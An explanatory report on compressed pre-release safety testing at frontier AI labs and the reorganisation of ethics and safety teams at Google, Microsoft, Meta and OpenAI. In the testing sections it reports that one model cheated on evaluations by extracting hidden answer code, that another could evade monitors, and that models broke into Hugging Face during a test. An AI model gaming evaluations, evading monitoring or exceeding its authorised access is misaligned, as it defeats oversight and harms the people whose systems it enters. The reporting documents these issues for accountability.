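GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big opportunity to apply its Preparedness Framework, a set of safety rules announced the year before. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post (reprinted in the Sun Journal) that members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the new tests to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. Testers compressed the evaluations into a single week, and one of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process."

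OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", though it recognised that the launch had been stressful. A member of its preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, said that one week was enough to complete the tests but accepted that the timing had been "squeezed". The team had rehearsed the tests for a few weeks before the launch date and had human evaluators standing by in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it had also agreed with company leaders that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested.

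The evidence for the one-week period is strong, because the company confirmed it and disputed only what it meant. But the week covered only the Preparedness Framework tests. According to GPT-4o's system card, outside specialists had been running adversarial tests on versions of the model since early March. Employees also expected the model to pass. The fallback dealt with a bad result but did much less about a shallow test, which might have missed a problem altogether. OpenAI warned its Safety Advisory Group that the group would also have limited time to analyse the results.

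The Post's sources blamed the launch date but did not say that a rival's plans had determined it. The case is therefore evidence that a deadline shortened review, but not that competition set the deadline. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future. "After that, we said, 'Let's not do it again,'" the preparedness team member recalled.

### From months to days, April 2025

Eleven months later the Financial Times reported that the problem had grown. Eight people, some of them OpenAI staff and some outside testers, said that testers now had "just days" for evaluations that had once taken several months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). Testers had six months to test GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said that some of its dangerous abilities were found only after two months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless'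 AI push* quotes a current tester on more powerful models: "This is when we should be more cautious, not less."

This time the sources did name competition as the reason. They said that OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, as The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarised the report. They also described two specific losses:

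- OpenAI had said it would fine-tune models to see whether they could be made more dangerous, for instance in biology. It had done this only with older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, a newer model, gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o and none for the newer models.
- Testers often worked on checkpoints instead of the version that customers would get. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI said that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

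Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The company said automated testing had made the work more efficient and that there was no standard requirement for procedures such as fine-tuning.

At least one tester had more than "just days". METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI models can work on their own, tested OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o4-mini for 15 days by OpenAI's count and three weeks by its own. Eight sources are a lot for a story of this kind, but each would have seen only part of the process, and people who think they had enough time have little reason to contact a newspaper.

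### Models released before their safety reports

A company can also release a model on time and publish the safety report later. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without a model card and published one about three weeks later. Google explained that the March version was experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments it had signed in 2024, which include promises about public reporting. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

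Much of this dispute is about when a model counts as released. Google told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveyed developers for its safety index, that one outside evaluator had between three and five weeks with Gemini 2.5 Pro before deployment. Google identified the version as "Preview 05-06", apparently named after 6 May, when the public had already been using earlier versions for about six weeks. Google seems to have counted the full commercial launch in June as the deployment. By that definition the testers had a reasonable amount of time, but the public would have had access to any harmful ability from March.

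OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report. The company said that the model was not a frontier model and did not need one. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, lists this omission alongside Google's.

xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published no safety report with it. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the company openly. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, answered that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, and in August xAI published a model card. It later told the Future of Life Institute that an outside tester had more than five weeks with the model, longer than any other company reported, but did not name the tester. If this is true, xAI gave its testers unusually generous access and then launched without showing anyone the results. A missing report is therefore poor evidence that a company skipped its tests. It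 does mean that customers and critics can't check the work while it still matters most.

### The missing risk tiers for GPT-6 Astra

By 2026 the law required some of this reporting. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, commits the company to giving each new model a risk tier for each of four dangers.

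In September the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company had not assigned tiers to the preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The models' system cards didn't mention the tiers and had no sections on the four dangers. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size.

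OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It described its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations. OpenAI had assessed the models under the older framework and put Astra in the highest category for cyber danger. But the Midas Project pointed out that the older framework includes no assessment of loss of control, a danger OpenAI had been warning about.

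OpenAI did publish evidence on loss of control. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on Astra's launch day, describes a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks in which the model received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning and could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to. OpenAI published these results without the overall rating that its framework promised, so readers of the card cannot tell how the company weighed the good result against the bad ones.

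The Midas Project had made a similar complaint in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It argued that the model's high cyber rating should have triggered extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging research. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Both disputes are about what OpenAI promised, and neither shows that anyone ran out of time, so they are weaker evidence about competition than the GPT-4o case.

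OpenAI's launch dates did move that year. In August it delayed Astra while it strengthened its security, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Parks (2026) reported in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* that the company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope.

### What the figures show

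Nobody appears to have published a dataset that tracks models from the end of training through testing to release. Such a dataset would need at least four dates for each model, and developers seldom publish more than the release date. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 model releases over eight years, but it measures how late models reached those regions, not how long testing took.

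The nearest substitute is a list of outside testers' access times by the Substack writer miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model compiled it from system cards and evaluators' reports, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected the results. These are some of its entries:

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
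| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about 1 week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 7 days or less |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
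| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Every testing period in the table is shorter than the four weeks in the EU's code. Testers had about a week in 2024 and up to three weeks in mid-2025, but less after that. "Months to days" describes the change since GPT-4. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before that model's launch, and by September 2024 some testers had only days.

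The table leaves out every model whose developer disclosed no testing period, and its rows are not strictly comparable because the testers were doing different jobs. It also includes little about the developers' own tests, which may have lasted longer. Still, the shortest period in the table is for Anthropic, which came first in the AI Safety Index. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

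### Can automation make up for the lost time?

OpenAI's argument about automated testing has some merit. Computers can run thousands of tests in parallel, and OpenAI can quickly check a new model against every jailbreak that worked on an old one. Two weeks of testing in 2026 may cover more than two months did in 2023. British experts needed six hours to break GPT-5.5's safeguards, which also shows that a short test can find a serious flaw.

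But automation mainly speeds up running the tests, and somebody still has to work out what the results mean. METR (2026) ran into this with GPT-5.6 Sol. It was trying to measure the model's time horizon: the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result depended on how METR counted the cheating:

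- As failures, the time horizon was about 11 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40).
- As successes, it was more than 270 hours, beyond what the tests can reliably measure.
- With those attempts left out, it was 71 hours (13 to 11,400).

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but it based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend in AI progress. More computers would not have helped much, because the difficulty was deciding what counted as a success.

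New tests are slow and expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal would have to buy details of each flaw for $50,000 to $100,000, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Existing tests lose their value as models reach near-perfect scores or learn to recognise when someone is evaluating them.

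The defence of shorter testing is fairly good for known dangers but weak for new ones. A developer could test this by giving one team two weeks with a model and another three months, then comparing what they found. No developer seems to have published such a comparison.

### What outside evaluators say about their access

In July 2026 some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time to test models before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. Several testers often had to share one connection to a model, with a capped number of requests, so they couldn't finish large tests in time. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed the short periods and limited access to the fact that companies let outsiders in voluntarily, and said that "as a result, you have to stay on their good side."

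Access has improved in some respects. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, its raw written reasoning, a version without guardrails, and information about incidents inside the company. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. METR said the review did not change its conclusions and that it had understood the purpose was to protect confidential information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

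Extra testing time just before launch may also come too late to prevent harm. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argued that a capable model with bad aims would do harm during training or internal testing, before any customer had it. An incident in July 2026 supports this view. During a safety test, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some evaluators therefore want outside testing to begin during training. That would also make it harder for a company to cut testing short in response to a rival's launch date, because much of the work would be finished before the final weeks.

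## Ethics teams reorganised at Google, Microsoft and Meta

A company can also weaken ethical review by changing who does it and who they report to. Google, Microsoft and Meta have all moved, split or closed ethics teams since 2020. The companies usually said they were bringing reviewers closer to the products, but many of the reviewers thought they were losing influence. Headcounts are not enough to judge who was right, because a small team with the power to block a launch may protect the public better than a much larger team without it.

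### Google: a disputed paper

In 2020 Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team. She was already known for a study showing that facial recognition was less accurate at identifying women and people of colour. That year she and several colleagues wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper about large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It warned that training these models uses a great deal of energy, that their training text is too vast to check properly for bias, and that readers may mistake fluent output for understanding. The models were key to Google's business, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020).

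*What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) describes how an executive named Megan Kacholia called Gebru to a last-minute video meeting in late November and told her to withdraw the paper or take the Google authors' names off it. On 2 December Gebru announced on Twitter that Google had forced her out.

Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI division, gave staff a different account. He said that the paper had reached the company's reviewers one day before its deadline instead of two weeks before, and that it ignored relevant research. He said that Gebru had then set conditions for staying, including that Google name everyone consulted in the review, and that Google had accepted her resignation. Gebru replied that she had never resigned. She had offered to discuss a leaving date, and Google ended her employment at once, citing an email in which she had criticised its diversity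 efforts. By 15 December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders had signed a petition denouncing the dismissal (MIT Technology Review, 2020).

Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, in February 2021. Mitchell had used software to search her work email for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said she had broken its conduct and security rules by moving confidential documents and private employee data out of the company. The same month, Google put Marian Croak, a vice-president of engineering, in charge of a new centre of expertise in responsible AI, according to *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team*.

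The two sides still disagree about whether the paper was good enough and whether Gebru resigned, but they agree that managers could decide whether Google's ethics researchers published criticism of a technology the company was developing. HOLO's *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, a short digest of Simonite's article, quotes one anonymous employee with experience of the company's research reviews, who said that resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising. The dispute concerned a publication rather than a product release, and it came about two years before ChatGPT.

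### Google's product reviewers

Another group at Google, the Responsible Innovation team (RESIN), did examine products before launch. It had about 30 people and checked whether internal projects complied with the company's AI Principles. In 2023 it carried out more than 500 reviews, or about 17 per team member, including a review of the chatbot Bard, according to Best of AI.

In January 2024 Google's responsible innovation team, RESIN, lost its founder and leader, Jen Gennai. Google moved 90% of the team's members to trust and safety, which fights abuse of Google's services, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. Sara Tangdall, the lead ethics specialist for the AI Principles, left in the same month. BTW Media mentioned no redundancies and noted that Google had hundreds of other people overseeing AI. A Google spokesman, Brian Gabriel, said the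 change would strengthen responsible innovation and extend it across the company, but wouldn't say how Google would manage RESIN's work.

Some employees doubted that Google could still keep its promises. Their doubt was reasonable, though the transfer itself may have been harmless. Trust and safety staff can review a product before launch if the company assigns them the job and gives them time and access to the plans. Google didn't say whether it had done so.

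Google reorganised again in August 2026. Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind during a restructuring that followed model delays and several prominent departures (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Later that month, news emerged that Google would move a responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported worries inside the company that the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* mentions a further fear that the team would lose access.

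Despite its name, this group does much of what a safety team does. It assesses the risks of Google's Gemini models, including chemical, biological and nuclear risks, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*. The fears about the move are predictions, and it happened only about three months ago. Google has also put reviewers in global affairs before, as RESIN worked there, in the compliance office, when it carried out its 500 reviews. But RESIN checked projects against a list of principles, whereas testing a model for dangerous abilities requires close contact with the people who train it.

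### Microsoft: a recorded explanation

Microsoft's ethics and society team turned the company's general AI principles into advice that designers could use. At its largest, in 2020, it had about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. The team created Judgment Call, a role-playing game in which designers imagined how a product might harm people. Microsoft cut the team to about seven people in October 2022, and on 6 March 2023 it told the remaining members in a video call that it was closing the team. Schiffer and Newton (2023) first reported the closure in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*.

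The newsletter Platformer obtained audio of a meeting held after Microsoft's October cut. John Montgomery, corporate vice-president of AI, told the ethics team that Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, were applying "very very high" pressure to get OpenAI's newest models "into customers hands at a very high speed". He said this was why much of the team would move to other parts of the company. One employee asked him to reconsider, saying that the company's negative effects on society had been significant. Montgomery replied that he didn't think he would, because "unfortunately the pressures remain the same".

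This is some of the best evidence that an ethics team lost staff because of haste, since Montgomery, a manager, gave the reason to the people affected soon after the decision. But he was describing what his superiors wanted, and a manager with bad news has a motive to blame people higher up. In the quoted remarks, he spoke of speed and did not name a rival.

The team's members said that leaders lost interest in long-term thinking as Microsoft concentrated on shipping AI tools faster than its competitors. Microsoft had a clear commercial motive, as it told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. The final closure is harder to interpret than the October cut because it came during a round of 10,000 redundancies across the company, and Microsoft may have closed the team partly to save money.

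In 2022 Microsoft's ethics team examined Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E to make pictures. In tests, a prompt with only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, produced images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". The team suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace that would sell an artist's work to people who searched for their name. Employees said Microsoft launched the tool in several countries without doing either. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch in response to the team's concerns. These accounts could both be true if Microsoft chose a different, weaker remedy.

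Microsoft said that closing the ethics and society team had not reduced its efforts. It kept the Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, and said it had increased the number of people doing such work over the previous six years. It later told Bove (2023), in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*, that "hundreds" of employees worked on AI ethics across the company. That reply addresses the charge that Microsoft stopped caring about ethics, but not a narrower complaint from former staff. They said that product teams often read the Office's principles and did not know how to apply them, and that the ethics and society team had existed to show them how. Microsoft could employ more people on AI ethics overall without anyone taking over that job.

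### Meta: from a central team to a questionnaire

Meta had two separate teams with similar names. Margaret Stewart, a vice-president, founded the Responsible Innovation team in 2018 to look for possible harms in the company's products. It had about two dozen members, including engineers and ethics specialists, and had some influence. For example, it advised Facebook Dating not to let users filter people by race, according to PC Gamer.

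Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team*, the company said it was still committed to the team's goals but preferred teams that each handled a specific issue. Money was probably part of the reason. Taylor (2022), in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*, noted that Meta had just reported its first fall in revenue since going public and that its shares had lost more than half their value that year. Members had no guarantee of another job, but Meta said in March 2023 that most were still at the company and worked directly with product teams.

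Meta broke up its Responsible AI team more gradually. It began to decentralise the team in 2022 and laid off some members in 2023, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*. In November 2023 it moved most of the remaining members to the group that builds generative AI (systems that produce text and images) and some to AI infrastructure. *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team to other groups* (Kaur, 2023) reported that Meta said it wanted them closer to the development of its core products. A month earlier, Meta had begun offering generative AI tools to all its advertisers.

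In 2025 Meta changed the review itself. Under the old system, no update could reach billions of users until risk assessors had approved it. Internal documents obtained by Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, described a new one:

1. The product team fills in a questionnaire about its project.
2. In most cases it gets an "instant decision" from an AI-driven system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them.
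3. The team itself verifies that it has met those requirements, and launches.
4. People review the project by hand if it involves new risks or if the product team asks for more feedback, but no longer by default.

Meta planned to automate up to 90% of risk assessments and was considering automating those in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Allyn and Bond listed growing competition from TikTok, OpenAI, Snap and others among the causes, along with a turn towards looser rules on speech.

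Meta objected to this description, saying that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that it audited the ones people did not review. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said that people write the rules in advance, software applies them, and anything the rules don't cover goes to a person. He confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision.

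The two accounts differ mainly on whether applying a rule counts as making a decision. For the public, it matters more whether anyone looks at a particular product before launch. Products used to wait for a reviewer's approval, but most now go ahead unless something prompts a person to look. The outcome therefore depends on how well the questionnaire separates dangerous projects from ordinary ones when the people filling it in want to launch.

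Meta says it conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, so even a small error rate matters. If the number were 20,000 and software handled 90% of them, people would examine 2,000. If the software wrongly cleared 1% of the other 18,000, it would let 180 risky changes reach users without proper review. Human assessors also make mistakes, especially when they are tired of forms, and nobody outside Meta can compare the two error rates.

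In October 2025 Meta laid off more than 100 people from its risk teams. Michel Protti, its chief privacy officer for products, told staff that the company had moved from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more consistent automated process, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). People would still review products with high or novel risks. Meta still had a large staff, with more than 3,000 people working mainly on privacy according to its *Privacy Progress Update*, but the cuts fell mostly on people who examined individual projects.

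### For and against embedding

Microsoft and Meta both defended their reorganisations as embedding, which means moving reviewers from a central team into product or research teams. Montgomery told the Microsoft team that it wasn't going away but "evolving", with more of the effort going into individual product teams.

The best argument for embedding ethics reviewers in product teams is timing. A central reviewer may first see a product when it is nearly finished, and any objection then means rework and a later launch. A reviewer who works alongside the engineers can object to a bad idea as soon as somebody proposes it, before anyone has built anything. This causes less delay, so a company racing its competitors has less reason to cut review. Embedded reviewers also learn how the product works, and they can give it more attention than a central team of 30 can give each of 500 projects a year.

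The main argument against embedding reviewers is that they will usually report to a product manager, who decides their pay, promotion and workload. Meta judges its product teams partly on how quickly they launch, so a reviewer who holds up a launch hurts the results of the manager who writes their appraisal, and has no fellow reviewers present for support. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, made a similar point about leaving risk decisions to product managers and engineers, saying that privacy is "not what they are primarily evaluated on". Krieger added that such self-assessments had sometimes become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks.

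Embedding ethics reviewers in product teams can also leave a company with no one who reviews its products together. Suppose one team gives a chatbot access to people's locations, another lets it remember past conversations and a third lets it search for individuals by name. Each team's reviewer may reasonably approve that team's feature, but the three combined could help a stalker, and only someone who sees all of them is likely to notice. Teams may also come to apply different standards, so that one rejects what another allows.

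*Meta Decentralizes AI Effort* argues that a central AI team is most valuable while the technology is new, because it can share lessons and set standards for everyone. It also suggests that centralisation had kept companies from profiting fully from AI. If the same holds for ethics reviewers, Microsoft and Meta broke up their central teams at a bad time, just as generative AI was reaching the public and few rules for it existed.

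A company can combine the two arrangements by embedding reviewers in product teams but having them report to a central office, which pays them and hears their disagreements with product managers. These reviewers get early access without depending on the managers whose products they may have to reject. This arrangement costs more, and product managers may hide their real plans from an outsider.

### Four questions for any reorganisation

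Frimpong recommends that anyone assessing a company's governance should examine the power to veto a release, the reporting lines and the independence of reviewers. Four questions turn that advice into something an outsider can ask after a reorganisation:

- **Who can stop a release?** If reviewers could block a launch before the change and can only advise after it, they have lost power, whatever the company calls the change.
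- **Who sets the reviewers' pay?** Reviewers will find it hard to oppose the person who decides on their pay and promotion.
- **Who sees all the risks?** Someone has to be able to compare products and notice harms that arise when people use them together.
- **Who publishes the findings?** If the company can keep every finding secret, a reviewer whom it overrules has no one else to persuade.

The table gives the best available answers for late 2026. The answers about pay are inferences from reporting lines, because companies don't publish who sets an individual reviewer's salary.

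| Question | Google | Microsoft | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can stop a release? | A corporate governance body, for models that reach a danger threshold | Executives in charge of AI governance, for frontier models | The Chief AI Officer and perhaps the risk director, for frontier models |
| Who sets the reviewers' pay? | Probably global affairs, for the 90 reviewers it took over | Probably product managers, for embedded reviewers | Probably the Chief AI Officer, for the risk director |
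| Who sees all the risks? | Unclear, as several units share the work | Unclear, though one office writes the rules | A company-wide review programme that relies heavily on software |
| Who publishes the findings? | Google, in model cards | Microsoft, in general transparency reports | Meta, in reports that it may redact |

Google has instead moved the 90 reviewers away from its product teams and into global affairs. There are sensible objections both to embedding, which critics say puts reviewers too close to the people who build products, and to Google's move, which critics fear takes them too far away. Global affairs doesn't depend on the launch of a particular model, so it may oversee them more neutrally than a product manager would. But its job is to present Google well to governments, and a frank report about a dangerous model would make that harder. The September 2025 version of Google's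 Frontier Safety Framework requires a corporate governance body to accept the safety case before a model that has reached a danger threshold goes on general release, but it gives no veto to the staff who do the testing.

Microsoft's arrangement is the hardest to judge. Executives take the final decision under its framework for frontier models, one of twelve such policies listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The company's transparency reports describe the review programme as a whole and seldom reveal what reviewers said about a particular product. Frimpong found less visible conflict over governance at Microsoft than at Google or OpenAI. That finding should be treated with care, because the 2022 recording became public only through a leak, and later conflict may have stayed hidden because nobody leaked it.

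Meta has published the most detail. *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026) describes its current system for ordinary products. Software usually makes a first pass, experts check it for accuracy, and the goal is for manual work to be "the fallback — not the default". This suggests more human checking than the 2025 documents did, but Protti does not make clear how much of it happens before launch.

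Meta has also been replacing its moderators with AI, and the results give some idea of what can go wrong, although moderators judge users' posts rather than new products. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that staff described "skeleton teams" and systems that miss nuance, especially in languages other than English. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people when acting against posts that broke its rules. Both accounts could be right, because a system can make fewer mistakes on average and still do badly in the hard cases that most need a person.

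Meta has also had trouble keeping specialists. In June 2026 its Superintelligence Labs hired the three founders and other staff of Virtue AI, a start-up that makes security tools for AI (Axios, *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security*, 2026). About four months later Meta said it was letting go of employees it had hired from the start-up. It blamed clashing work styles and said the Labs remained focused on safety (Gold, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, 2026). Meta's explanation does not suggest that competition played a part, but the company lost expertise it had recently recruited.

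Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets out a separate procedure for the company's most capable models, covering chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A Director of Alignment and Risk runs the assessments, supervised by the Chief AI Officer, who must provide enough staff, money and computing power. One passage allows either of them to approve a model or demand more testing, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment. The director therefore probably can't release a model over the Chief AI Officer's objection, and it is less clear whether the director can stop a release that the Chief AI Officer wants.

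Meta is also developing a channel for employees to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they choose and with protection from retaliation. The reports will go to an internal governance team, the director and the Chief AI Officer, so the Chief AI Officer would also receive reports about their own conduct.

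## Safety teams reorganised at OpenAI

Google, Microsoft and Meta mostly reorganised people who looked for harms such as bias and abuse, while the biggest changes at OpenAI affected safety teams. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly because they feared what very powerful AI could do, so one might expect its safety staff to be better protected from commercial pressure than ethics staff elsewhere.

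Dave Willner, OpenAI's head of trust and safety, stepped down in July 2023. The company gave up looking for a successor and replaced the division with three groups (Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness), according to Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Two smaller teams dealt with the wider effects of AGI.

| Team | Its job | What happened to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
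| Superalignment | Finding ways to control AI more capable than people | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Advising on whether OpenAI and society were ready for AGI | OpenAI dissolved it in October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's mission that AGI should benefit everyone | OpenAI dissolved it in February 2026 |
| Safety Systems | Deploying models safely | Its head left in July 2026, and OpenAI put safety and research under one executive |
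| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks and designing safeguards | OpenAI divided its work by subject in July 2026 but denies disbanding it |

### Superalignment and the 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who ran its alignment research. Developers usually shape a model's behaviour by having people rate its answers, which stops working once the model does things that people can't check. The team gave itself four years to find a better method. In its best-known experiment, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised the training of GPT-4, much as people might one day have to supervise an AI more intelligent than they are. On language tasks, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, which was far better than the smaller model but below GPT-4's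 own best.

OpenAI pledged to give this work 20% of the computing power it had secured "to date", spread over four years. The Next Web shortens this to 20% of the company's compute, which would have been a much larger promise. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, the pledge was worth 20 units in total. If its supply later grew to 1,000 units, those 20 would be only 2% of it. The pledge also set no timetable within the four years, so leaders could deliver very little in the first year and still say they were keeping it.

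In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to the promised 20% of computing power and that leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Leike confirmed part of this under his own name, writing that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI does not appear to have published figures showing how much the team received. The refusals are well supported, but they don't prove that OpenAI had broken its four-year pledge after ten months. After OpenAI dissolved the team, outsiders could no longer tell who was supposed to receive the computing power.

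Sutskever and Leike both left in mid-May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days, saying it would integrate the work into its other research. Leike said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time. He wanted more effort on security, monitoring and preparing for the next generation of models, and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do.

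Leike's criticism carries weight because he ran the team and spoke under his own name. However, he blamed the company's focus on products and did not say that pressure from a particular rival had caused it. He also joined Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, later that month. Sutskever was friendlier when he left, saying he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. He had been one of the directors who removed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but Altman returned within days. The team might have struggled after that dispute even if OpenAI had had no competitors.

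Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, saw the failed removal of Altman as the turning point, because three directors who focused on AGI safety lost their seats. He told Fortune (2024) that people who worked mainly on AGI safety and preparedness were being "increasingly marginalized". He also said he had no access to what happened behind the scenes, so his account is better evidence of how safety staff felt than of what OpenAI's leaders intended.

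On 28 May 2024 OpenAI announced a safety committee made up of board members, including Altman, and some staff. Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, found it hard to see this as more than a public relations effort, because the directors lacked the expertise of the people who had just left. That criticism became somewhat less persuasive in September, when Altman left the committee and OpenAI said the committee could delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns. None of the five teams in the table is known to have had that power.

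### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

Many people who left OpenAI before Leike had promised never to criticise it. Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox revealed the arrangement in May 2024. It worked through pay:

1. OpenAI paid staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of future profits. For long-serving employees these could be worth far more than their savings.
2. When employees left, the company gave them a limited time to sign a general release.
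3. The release banned them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and from revealing that the ban existed.
4. If they refused, OpenAI's documents allowed it to cancel units they had already earned, or to shut them out of the sales at which they could turn units into cash.

Kokotajlo refused to sign, expecting to lose units that he said made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned units, that he had not known about the clause and that it embarrassed him. Piper then published company documents with such terms and his signature on them. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their units and released them from the ban, unless the company had made the same promise to them.

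Few former employees criticised OpenAI in public before May 2024, but this is poor evidence that they were content, because under the agreements criticism could have cost them a great deal of money. The sudden increase in complaints that summer may partly reflect people's new freedom to speak rather than a decline in the company's conduct.

On 4 June 2024, 13 people published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, six of whom stayed anonymous, and two had ties to Google DeepMind. The signatories argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight and hold a great deal of information about risk that they do not have to share. They said ordinary whistleblower laws would not help much, because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks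 that worried them came from conduct that was not yet illegal.

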